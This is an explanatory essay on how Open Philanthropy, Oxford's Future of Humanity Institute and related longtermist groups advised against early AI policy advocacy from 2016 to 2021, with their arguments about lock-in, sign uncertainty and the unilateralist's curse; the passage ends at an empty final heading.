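# How longtermists stopped warning against early AI policy advocacy

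## Who gave the advice to wait, and whom did it reach?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists regard advanced artificial intelligence as one of the gravest dangers to that future, and since about 2015 they have funded and worked on the question of how governments and companies should handle it. From roughly 2016 to 2021, the main funder of this work and the researchers and career advisers around it warned against policy advocacy, meaning lobbying, campaigning or advising officials to get a particular law or rule adopted. They first wanted to know which policies would help. By spring 2023, several of them were publishing policy proposals, and new groups were lobbying and campaigning.

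Most of the people involved belonged to effective altruism or moved in its circles. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes effective altruism as a research field and a practical community that looks for the best ways to do good and tries to put them into practice. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, brought its ideas together. An early paper by Ord compared health programmes in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness varied by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who did not prioritise could easily forgo 99% of the good they could have done. Longtermism extends this reasoning to people who do not exist yet. If the future may hold far more lives than the present, even a small cut in the chance of human extinction can outweigh a great deal of good done today. Many effective altruists do not accept this argument. In a 2019 survey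 of the movement, 40% ranked the long-term future as the top cause.

Longtermists were worried about a kind of AI that did not exist yet. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called it "transformative AI" and defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed test, which a system could pass in any of three ways. It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing another technology that causes such a transition. It could do the work behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or it could itself be the technology that causes the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. The definition does not require a machine to think like a person,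 or even to be good at most things. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

### The funder, the career adviser and the research groups

Karnofsky was writing as a leader of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this story. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

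The funder's AI grants started in 2015, when few philanthropists were in the field. In their retrospective, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen, two of the funder's executives, write that there were few obvious things to fund, so the money went to academic research, new institutions and training people. In May 2016, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made AI a major priority for the year. He mainly committed senior staff time, because he saw few projects ready for a grant. Five years later, the funder still could not find good AI governance projects as fast as it wanted to fund them. When a field has more money than projects, the funder's opinion of what counts as a good project matters a lot.

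"AI governance" here covers the norms, policies, laws, politics and institutions, including those of companies, that affect what AI does to society. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a 2020 account by Muehlhauser, the head of that grantmaking programme, uses the term this way.

The career adviser was 80,000 Hours, a charity named after the rough number of working hours in a career. It publishes guides, interviews and job listings for people who want their work to do as much good as possible. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* reports that the charity had received about £45 million by January 2026. Over £20 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, under its old and new names, in gifts that began in 2017. The next donor on the list gave between £1 million and £2 million.

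The research groups were at Oxford. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005 to study what he and his colleagues saw as the biggest questions facing civilisation, including human extinction. It began with three salaried researchers besides the director, and the Oxford Martin School, another part of the university, supplied 60% of its money up to 2016. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and promised £13.3 million in 2018, becoming what Sandberg calls FHI's "most important funder". Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the second gift as the largest in the history of the university's philosophy faculty.

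The headline figure overstates the institute's real budget. Open Philanthropy made part of the money conditional on successful hiring, according to its grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*. The faculty processed FHI's appointments slowly and then, from 2020, froze them. A large part of the grant stayed unspent. Even so, FHI reached about 40 staff before the pandemic. It closed on 16 April 2024.

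Open Philanthropy's grants paid for, among other things, FHI's Governance of AI programme, which grew into the institute's largest team. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, had started a research group on AI governance at Yale in 2016 and came to FHI in 2017. The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, in 2018. In 2021, according to GovAI, it left the university to become an independent nonprofit, and Dafoe took a senior post at the AI company DeepMind. Open Philanthropy kept funding GovAI after it left Oxford. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of effective altruism, lists nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. The next two sources gave a little over $600,000 and $170,000, and the smaller of them, Effective Altruism Funds, got much of its own money from Open Philanthropy.

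### Why a few documents could steer a field

In 2021 the funder's governance lead estimated that there were a few thousand committed longtermists in the world. The rough calculation was about 6,500 active effective altruists times the 40% from the survey, or 2,600. By comparison, the United States had around 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Only a small fraction of the longtermists worked on AI governance; one guess from about the same time was 60 people. A single forum post can reach everyone in a group that size within a week, and most of them will have met the writer.

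The advice also came from one circle. In September 2017 Carrick Flynn (2017), who handled recruitment at FHI, told would-be recruits in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that many of them, however talented, would struggle to contribute directly for now. The people who commented on drafts included Karnofsky and Muehlhauser from the funder, Dafoe, Ben Garfinkel and Jade Leung from the Oxford programme, and Miles Brundage. Brundage had put together a guide to AI policy careers, which 80,000 Hours launched shortly before Wiblin (2017) interviewed him about it that June in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. Flynn said that none of the commenters should be taken as endorsing the essay. The essay referred readers to the 80,000 Hours guide, as did the governance lead's advice of 2021. A newcomer who followed the links from any of these texts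 would soon reach another.

Newcomers had few other places to turn. When 80,000 Hours first recommended AI governance as a career, hardly any jobs dealt with the problems it thought most important, and the work "largely meant researching nascent ideas", according to its 2024 *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*. A graduate in 2018 who asked how to work on catastrophic AI risk would probably have heard similar advice from their adviser, likely employer and likely funder.

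In 2016 Karnofsky listed among his reservations the possibility that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", with its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its views. He was talking about the importance of AI risk, not about policy, but the same people discussed both. As a partial remedy, Open Philanthropy looked for critics, asking 35 AI researchers outside its usual contacts for a conversation. It had spoken with 25 by the time he wrote. Most were broadly supportive, though most had not given the subject much time. A few whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk.

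Berger and Oehlsen say that Open Philanthropy left grantees wide latitude and backed many who disagreed with it about the risks and the remedies. Its AI governance lead said in 2021 that most of its money in the field supported people who, as far as anyone knew, were not longtermists and who may never have heard the word. These grantees had little reason to hold back because of an essay on a forum for effective altruists. The advice had its full effect only on the small group that read it, but that group was also the most likely to have lobbied about catastrophic risk, since hardly anyone else took the subject seriously.

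### From research to law

The caution applied more to some kinds of AI policy work than to others. People in the field distinguished several stages between a question and a working law.

Strategy researchers look for the broad course that would best help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI. They might ask, for example, whether it would help at all to require a licence for training very large AI models. The answer depends on other questions, such as how soon transformative AI will come and whether the main danger lies with the few leading companies. If licensing would help, it becomes an intermediate goal, something to pursue because it should improve the eventual outcome. Policy development then turns the goal into a text that an official could use, specifying how large "very large" is, which agency issues the licence and what happens to a company that ignores the rule. These details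 matter a lot because one loophole can make a regulation useless. Advocacy is the work of getting the text adopted, including choosing who should ask whom, and when. Implementation is what civil servants and companies do once the rule exists.

Some people in the field put a step called "tactics research" between strategy and policy development. An example is FHI's proposal for a windfall clause, a plan to spread the gains from advanced AI across humanity instead of leaving them with the companies that build it. Part of the hope was that developers would then have less reason to race.

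Open Philanthropy and the Oxford researchers constantly called for more strategy research. They mostly wanted to postpone advocacy and implementation. Policy development fell somewhere in between, because one could draft and study options, partly for practice, without pressing them on a government. Open Philanthropy did make exceptions. Muehlhauser said it would support advocacy for goals it had come to trust, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that an AI system is safe. The funder also paid for training and advice for governments.

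The later stages also inform the earlier ones. People who talk to officials learn which powers an agency has and what it would refuse to do, and strategy researchers need to know that too. Putting off advocacy until the research was finished therefore delayed some of the evidence the researchers needed.

### Chronology, 2016 to 2023

- May 2016: Karnofsky makes AI risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy and warns of premature regulation.
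- June 2017: 80,000 Hours opens its podcast with an interview about careers in AI policy.
- September 2017: Flynn advises most newcomers to prepare now and act later.
- 2017: Dafoe sets up the Governance of AI programme at FHI.
- July 2018: Open Philanthropy recommends up to £13.4 million for FHI over three years.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors.
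- 2020: Muehlhauser explains why the funder backs so few specific policy goals.
- 2021: The funder's governance lead again advises longtermists to build skills and credibility first; GovAI leaves Oxford.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* appears, with a note that events since the survey have opened "various policy windows".
- Spring 2023: Several people who had counselled patience publish policy proposals.

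In this history, "premature" meant "before we know which policies help", not "before AI matters". Karnofsky warned of premature regulation in the same text that gave AI more senior staff time than any of the funder's other causes. He did also think that the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did a lot of good, so regulating them would have done some harm for little benefit. But the doubt that lasted was about whether regulation would help or hurt. In 2020, Muehlhauser could not say whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it by letting countries with weaker safety standards take the lead. The field calls this sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. It is a different problem from not knowing whether one can achieve the goal.

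## What did the funder and the Oxford researchers advise from 2016 to 2021?

Most of the advice is in four documents. Karnofsky wrote the first in May 2016, Flynn wrote the second in September 2017, and the head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme wrote the other two in late 2020 and July 2021. In all four, the writer considered it too early to press governments for most kinds of AI law. The documents differ more on what people should do in the meantime and how long the wait might last.

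### Too early for laws, but not for analysis

In 2016 Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it might, for instance, drive research underground or abroad.

Karnofsky also worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, for example by terrorists or authoritarian governments, they would seek attention for the subject, and the more they got, the more likely a hasty law would become. He believed that efforts to publicise AI risk had already contributed to crude and inaccurate press coverage. Such coverage could also turn AI researchers against the whole discussion, and he wanted the leading ones to play a major part in it.

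Karnofsky was still interested in funding credible public analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts only made the case against doing so for the foreseeable future. He thought AI risk had by then received so much publicity that premature regulation was "already a live risk", whatever Open Philanthropy did. Arguing publicly against a law is also taking part in politics, so his 2016 position left room for a kind of advocacy, though the example he gave was of arguing for restraint.

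He also wanted policy institutions to imagine different ways transformative AI might arrive and decide how governments, companies and scientists should respond to each. They would then ask AI researchers which early signs would show that a given scenario was becoming more likely. They could start with questions about surveillance and drones.

Karnofsky thought that when transformative AI was very close, many people would be intensely aware of its benefits and risks and would work to manage them. He stated this as a belief and did not argue for it. It made patience easier, because if he was right, a funder could spend the early years on preparation without missing the moment to act.

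### Building a field, and a seat on a board

A year later Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, Dewey (2017), described its strategy in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* as field building, which means increasing the number and quality of people who work on a problem. Dewey thought a good outcome was much more likely if professionals had spent years working on transformative AI and criticising one another's work before it arrived than if it came as a surprise and hardly anyone had made a career of thinking about it. A funder can also measure a field's growth, but can't test which grants improved the future.

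Dewey knew where to find people for technical safety research, because university machine-learning departments already had people with the right skills. Finding people for strategy research was harder, because no academic discipline combined geopolitics, the history of technology and a working knowledge of machine learning. He admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field" and called its strategy activities scattered and experimental.

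The early governance grants fit that description. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Yale $299,320 for Dafoe's research on the global politics of advanced AI. The grant covered two research assistants, travel, conferences and part of the cost of working in Oxford. Open Philanthropy later gave Oxford about $430,000 for the same research. Its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* lists a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017 for a fellowship, research and meetings on governance.

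In March, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a far larger grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory. Under the arrangement, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. This grant was also meant as preparation. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and it thought that working closely with a leading laboratory would help it react to many possible situations. It also expected such laboratories to help shape the policy debate once transformative AI seemed near.

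So the funder was wary of influencing governments too early but wanted influence over a leading AI company as soon as possible. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

### What Flynn told newcomers

Flynn thought that a shortage of "disentanglement research" was holding up everything else. He used the term for taking a problem so vague that nobody knows how to study it and turning it into questions that people can study. One example, which came from Ben Garfinkel, was to ask how AI might plausibly develop and how the policy implications of each path would differ. AI might improve steadily, as industrial technology did, or jump suddenly from its present level to beyond human ability. In 2017 researchers had no good list of such scenarios,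 which would have let them say that a policy would help in some scenarios but not others.

Flynn had tried this research and failed, and he had watched much cleverer people struggle with it. He thought very few people could do it, and he knew no way to identify them except by their past success. Some of his reviewers doubted this research was so central. They disagreed about how many well-defined questions were already available and how much the answers would help.

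Until the research advanced, Flynn wrote, most policy work would have to wait. He reported "a wide consensus in the community" against acting or proposing concrete policy prematurely, and he agreed with it. The questions he considered unanswered were ordinary ones, of a kind that a legislator might put to an expert witness:

- Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser?
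- Should there be a national AI laboratory?
- Should governments spend more on AI research?
- How should they regulate lethal autonomous weapons?
- Should there be strict liability for AI accidents, so that whoever is responsible pays even without having been careless?

One reason to hold back was that a group that has just lobbied for a law will struggle to get the opposite law passed. Flynn also distrusted rules of thumb from other areas of policy. Thoughtful people had given him at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, antitrust law and opposition to autonomous weapons might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good. Nobody held these positions firmly, and Flynn found them very counterintuitive, but anyone who could not rule them out would have little advice to give legislators.

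Flynn did not survey anyone to establish the consensus, but he was well placed to notice one because of his recruiting work and the people who had read his drafts. He recorded some of those readers' disagreements in endnotes, and none of them was about whether the consensus existed. Even a reader who argued at length against waiting took the consensus for granted.

He made exceptions for what he called robust recommendations, which looked good despite the uncertainty about strategy. Governments could fund safety research, commit to a principle of developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth recommendation, that they fund joint research projects between governments, in relatively neutral countries and with open membership.

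Miles Brundage pointed out that such advice quickly becomes difficult. People "know" that arms races are probably bad, but there are many ways to avoid one, and nobody knew which was best. A big international project might leak information and politicise the issue. Governments could instead subsidise existing developers that opened themselves to inspection, but that would have drawbacks too. Money for safety research was the only one of Flynn's exceptions that an official could have acted on more or less as it stood.

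Flynn was in effect asking everyone else to learn how to change policy before anyone could tell them which policies to change. He told them to go to graduate school, take relevant internships and stay close to the effective altruism community. Above all, he wanted them in positions of influence, especially in the US federal government. His list of useful careers included lobbying, electoral politics and advising technology companies on policy. If the research took a long time and AI came quickly, the community might have "a very narrow window of time" to mobilise a great many people, and those already in place could act at short notice.

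Flynn's essay now carries the label "No longer endorsed", without a date or a reason.

### Close to government, without a list of demands

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant in Washington, $55 million over five years for a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's first head, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence services.

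Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that demands for government action would become more frequent if AI kept progressing quickly. Government action could then matter a great deal, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. The funder wanted officials to have good advice available. It also thought that people in national security often focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. CSET would brief officials, write papers with practical policy options, and prepare people for government jobs.

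Open Philanthropy saw a risk that its own grant would bring on regulation too early, its usual worry, by helping CSET draw attention to AI and security. It believed that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. It also conceded that the grant might be premature, because people understood advanced AI so poorly that useful advice might not yet be possible. It still committed nearly twice what it had promised OpenAI. It later added $42 million, bringing the total to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, according to CSET. Flynn, who had told others to move towards government, became a research fellow at CSET, as Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* notes.

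Muehlhauser's 2020 account of the governance grants began with a success from nuclear security, to show the good that technology policy could do. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, two American foundations paid for a study of the danger. Ash Carter and his co-authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed afterwards to draft a bill with the senators' staff. By 2013 the resulting programme had helped to eliminate more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser said he did not think that AI was a similar risk, or that AI arms control was urgent.

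Unlike Carter, who could tell the senators what to do, Muehlhauser had no concrete list of intermediate goals for AI, because the funder's views about which goals would help were still changing too much. For example, he could not say whether it would be good to speed up AI development in general. Faster economic growth from AI might make politics less zero-sum, but faster AI development would leave less time to make AI safe. He often passed over goals that might turn out to be harmful, because that possibility lowered their expected value too much.

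The funder therefore paid for research into how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, and for training and recruiting people. It allowed itself some advocacy, including two reports in 2020 that were part of an effort to raise awareness of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system is safe. The work that Muehlhauser had found helpful included a seminar series on AI for congressional staff, officials and some members of Congress. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that the funder supported, ran the series.

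The programme was growing. Muehlhauser listed 37 grants since 2015 that aimed at least partly to improve AI governance, 17 of them from 2020. His rough guess was that 22 of the 37 went almost entirely to governance work. The number of grants is a poor guide to the amount of money, though, since he listed only two for 2019 and one of those was $55 million for CSET.

### Preparing for a "crunch time"

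In July 2021 the governance lead was franker about the lack of progress when addressing a narrower audience of people who already knew effective altruism and longtermism. After hundreds of hours of discussion, the lead and other experienced people in the field agreed very little on which goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Agreement might have declined over the previous few years, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

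The governance lead described three bottlenecks, each of which made the others worse. Very few longtermists had the right skills. The funder could have paid other people to pursue good intermediate goals, but it did not know which goals were good. It could have paid other people to find out, but it was hard to define research projects that would answer a longtermist's question unless the researcher thought about the problem as a longtermist would.

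In 2017 Flynn expected research to produce concrete recommendations and then "open up the floodgates" for policy work. By 2021 several people, including the governance lead, had spent years on that research, and it was not clear that they understood the strategic picture much better. The governance lead still wanted more research but now expected some of the answers to come simply from watching events, which made the wait more open-ended. None of the four documents said how much clarity would be enough, so a conscientious reader could have kept preparing indefinitely.

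The governance lead suggested that the preparation might become useful during an "AI crunch time", a possible period of one to twenty years in which people would make the decisions that most affected how transformative AI turned out. If it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. Technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places would make many of the decisions, along with companies that had enormous computing power. A few chip companies might matter too.

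Longtermists could therefore spend years building credibility so that they would hold responsible positions when the time came. The funder had set up a Technology Policy Fellowship for people considering this path in the United States, including those who knew little about how policy worked. The governance lead called all this advice tentative and hoped that some people would try quite different strategies, as long as they took care to avoid accidental harm.

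Someone who began on this path in 2021 might have had only four years before crunch time started. The governance lead warned that many of the most important decisions might come before then and would be hard to recognise far in advance.

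## Why might early advocacy do lasting harm?

A failed lobbying campaign wastes some money and time, but the people who advised waiting worried more about successful ones, because a law or an arms race can outlast the reasons for it. They usually wrote only a sentence or two about each danger.

### Laws that are hard to reverse

Flynn's point that a group will struggle to follow a law with its opposite is an argument from path dependence, the idea that early choices narrow later ones. Lock-in is the extreme case, where an early policy, framing or coalition has become hard to reverse. Suppose a group persuades Congress to set up a national AI laboratory, one of the ideas Flynn was unsure about, and decides three years later that the laboratory is making things worse. By then the laboratory has staff, contractors and a senator who wants to keep it in the state. The group also has to tell the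 officials it persuaded that it was wrong.

Flynn gave no evidence that laws last, but the economist Freitas-Groff later found some. *How long do policy changes matter* covers more than 800 policies that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in American state referendums since 1900. Because luck plays a large part in votes that close, the policies that just passed should resemble the ones that just failed, and a later difference between the two groups probably comes from the vote itself. A hundred years on, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. The explanation that best fitted the data was that people stop thinking about the issue after the vote, so the policy stays on or off the books whether or not the current electorate wants it.

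So a bad AI law might well last for decades. But the absence of a good one might last just as long, since more than 60% of the proposals that narrowly lost were still not law after a century. This persistence makes the first decision more important, but it isn't a reason to decide either way.

AI laws may also be less durable than most. Freitas-Groff found less persistence for policies that affected many people directly, had a lot of news coverage beforehand, or were likely to attract more interest after the vote, though this last difference was not dramatic. Freitas-Groff also found hints that policies with negotiable terms, such as taxes, persist less. Proposals that failed in Congress, for example, often passed later in a weaker form. An AI law would probably be debated again each time the technology advanced, and many of its terms would be numbers that a legislature can change, such as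 the size of model it covers.

In a long 2017 comment below Flynn's essay, a reader using the name klevanoff argued that path dependence in policymaking was also a reason not to wait. People who advise officials early gain contacts and a reputation, so officials listen to them more later. If careful people decline to recommend anything, less careful people will do so and gain that influence instead. First impressions also last, so it might matter a good deal whether officials first encountered AI as a safety problem or as a military advantage. Klevanoff also thought that reversible mistakes were worth making early, while people could learn from them without much harm, but admitted that people may not know beforehand which mistakes are reversible.

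### Sign uncertainty in numbers

Lock-in would be welcome if everyone knew which laws were good. In a footnote to his 2020 account, Muehlhauser worked out how a grant's value changes when the funder doesn't know which laws are good.

He began with a $1 million grant that has a 60% chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

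0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

so each unit costs $25,000. Then he made harm possible. The chance of a large benefit stays at 40%, but there is now a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of achieving nothing. The expected value becomes

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

and each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but the same money now buys half as much.

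Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. Muehlhauser argued that this approach leaves room for more failures that achieve nothing than failures that do harm, because a harmful grant cancels out a success elsewhere as well as losing the money. He added that this was ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The second grant is still worth 20 units, so it loses out only if the funder can do more good with the money elsewhere. Muehlhauser said that uncertainty about whether a goal would do good or harm could push it below the benefit per dollar that Open Philanthropy looked for, though Open Philanthropy had not yet settled on that threshold for its longtermist grants.

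He had met the problem more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other work, such as grants to machine-learning researchers for making AI systems do what people intend, though he thought no field was free of it. In another footnote he wrote that even the governance work he had picked out as helpful typically carried some remaining uncertainty about whether it would do more good than harm. The funder was already backing work that might turn out to be harmful, and had to decide how much doubt was too much. Doing nothing may also cause harm if companies are building more dangerous systems every year and no law restrains them, so that risk has to be weighed too.

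Another reader of Flynn's essay doubted that research would ever make policy goals clear enough. The reader wrote that trying to foresee everything that could go wrong with a policy is a bit like trying to do so for the design of an AI system, except that people are more likely to get a chance to correct a policy. The reader thought it might be better to start, watch what happens and adjust.

### Development that moves abroad or underground

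Karnofsky and Muehlhauser feared that a rule could push AI development towards less careful people. This can happen only if the rule is burdensome enough to be worth avoiding and developers are able to avoid it.

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes how biologists easily avoided legislators' clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. They didn't have to move abroad, because small scientific advances took their work outside the bans' scope. Parson is an environmental lawyer, and Open Philanthropy began funding his research on AI in 2017. He thinks this problem is common with technologies that are hard to define, including AI. The public and politicians give one name to a varied collection of methods, so a rule written for that name covers some harmless work and misses some dangerous work.

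Controls have held up much better in civil aviation and nuclear power. At Three Mile Island, the one large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, so little radiation reached the public that the projected number of deaths is zero. Nobody could calculate the risks of such complicated systems precisely. But the danger came from a fairly small number of facilities, or in aviation from highly standardised ones, and technically competent organisations ran them. Regulators could require several layers of protection and check that they were in place. Parson contrasted these cases with gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could by then buy for about $200. He thought that when so many people can use a technology at home, governments either step in early, during the research, or hope for the best.

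The strength of this objection to an AI law depends on which of these cases AI resembles. If only a few companies have the computing power to build the most dangerous systems, they can't easily hide, so the worry about underground research is weak. The worry about other countries remains, because even a government that can easily enforce a rule at home may see a less careful foreign rival overtake its companies.

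### Hostile researchers and alarmed governments

Karnofsky worried about turning AI researchers against the discussion of risk because he expected many of them to oppose regulation. Losing their goodwill would have hurt Open Philanthropy, which considered such researchers the best judges of which technical safety problems were promising and whose work was impressive.

He became slightly more optimistic after talking with outside researchers, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories, because he met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But they were talking to a funder about its plans, many of which were for research grants, so their goodwill is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to proposed legislation. An open letter on autonomous weapons from AI and robotics researchers in July 2015, which Parson cites among the growing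 calls for strict controls or prohibitions, is better evidence. At least some researchers were willing to support limits on a particular use of their work.

Governments might instead become too interested in AI. Warning a defence ministry that AI could be dangerous because it will be so powerful might also encourage the ministry to pursue it. "It is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it," Flynn wrote, and one of the tentative arguments he had heard was that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad.

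Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed in 1939 that splitting a uranium atom released more neutrons than it took to trigger the split. He realised that a chain reaction could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German nuclear threat and underestimated how likely the Americans were to use the bomb offensively.

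Klevanoff responded to this sort of worry by arguing that governments were noticing AI anyway. China had released a national AI strategy a few months earlier. Officials in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, but they had noticed Vladimir Putin's comments that month about AI's strategic importance. If safety advocates kept quiet, they would not prevent a race, and officials would learn about AI from people who wanted to win one. This reply is strong where officials are already paying attention, but weaker where an advocate would be telling them something new, such as a specific and alarming way to use AI in war.

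### When anyone can act alone

Rotblat's decision interested Bostrom and his co-authors because he could make it alone, whatever other physicists thought. They also describe a decision of this kind that was much more clearly a mistake. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two for hunting and "a touch of home", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

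The authors call this pattern the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take some step alone, the one with the rosiest view of it decides for everybody. Nobody has to be selfish or even biased. Suppose that *N* people each estimate the value of an initiative, that each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and that each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, each person has some probability *p* of wrongly thinking it positive, and the probability that at least one of them acts is

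1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single person mistakenly judges it to be positive about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more reliable, but the highest estimate, which determines what happens, becomes less reliable. Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, writes that the winner may well have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

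To counteract this, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone should hold back just enough to cancel the effect. They might share their information first, or discount their own optimism. In one version of the model, this means that each of two people acts only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it to be above 1. They might also keep their own opinion but let the group decide. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines.

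The unilateralist's curse applies only partly to lobbying, because no lobbyist can pass a law alone. Bostrom and colleagues list democratic lawmaking among the institutions that often guard against unilateral action. The curse applies better to publicity, since one person can give a frightening interview or give a senator an idea, and nobody can take it back.

The same mathematics applies when a project needs everyone's consent. The most pessimistic person then decides, and too few good projects go ahead. The paper's example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. In a small field where one funder supplied most of the money, a would-be campaigner may have been closer to this position than to Thomas Austin's. The principle of conformity also covers such cases, where it implies that cautious people should object less often.

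The model also depends on errors being independent. But the people who shaped the advice to wait read one another's drafts, so if one of them was wrong about early policy, the others were probably wrong in the same direction, and deferring to the group would not correct the mistake.

History also gives some reason to doubt the case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many important advances came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have tried to stop. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote on the leak among the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an online forum, builds on this concession. In defence of conformity, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars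 were often too deferential for other reasons, so a little extra rashness helped them. On that view, the right amount of conformity depends on how deferential a community already is, and the longtermists working on AI policy in 2017 do not seem to have been too willing to dissent.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

All these arguments favour waiting until people know more. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* why waiting can fail. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he thought that people can control a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and that by the time those effects are apparent, control has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012)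 quotes a shorter version that begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

Parson separates the problem into knowledge and control. Many of a technology's effects are hard to know early because they appear only after people use it widely and have changed their habits to suit it. Control becomes harder as companies and customers come to depend on the technology and resist restrictions. For example, governments began to clean up cars only after they had let millions of dirty ones onto the road.

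Parson thinks the starkest versions of the dilemma are too gloomy. Regulators often catch up when a new technology causes a familiar kind of harm, such as air pollution, that they can measure and already have the means to control. But acting late works only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, and longtermists worried about AI precisely because they thought something irreversible might. Parson also expects regulators to have more trouble when the risks depend on how people choose to use a technology, as they often do with AI. Someone who waits for research to reveal those risks may learn of them only once the technology is widely used and harder to control.

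According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted governments to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions whose errors they could discover quickly and correct easily. He did not conclude that they should rush to regulate. He also thought that competition between companies or countries made errors harder to correct, because competitors concentrate on improving one approach and stop looking for alternatives. In AI policy, his advice would favour, for example, a duty to report very large training runs over a new national laboratory, because a government can drop a reporting duty without having to close an institution.

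Parson likewise recommends acting earlier and under more uncertainty, with controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. He would give more of this power to technically expert bodies, and he admits that this moves some authority away from elected ones. But if laws persist because people stop paying attention to them, as Freitas-Groff's research on referendums suggests, a law that is easy to change may go unchanged. It needs an expiry date or someone assigned to review it.

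### When is waiting worth it?

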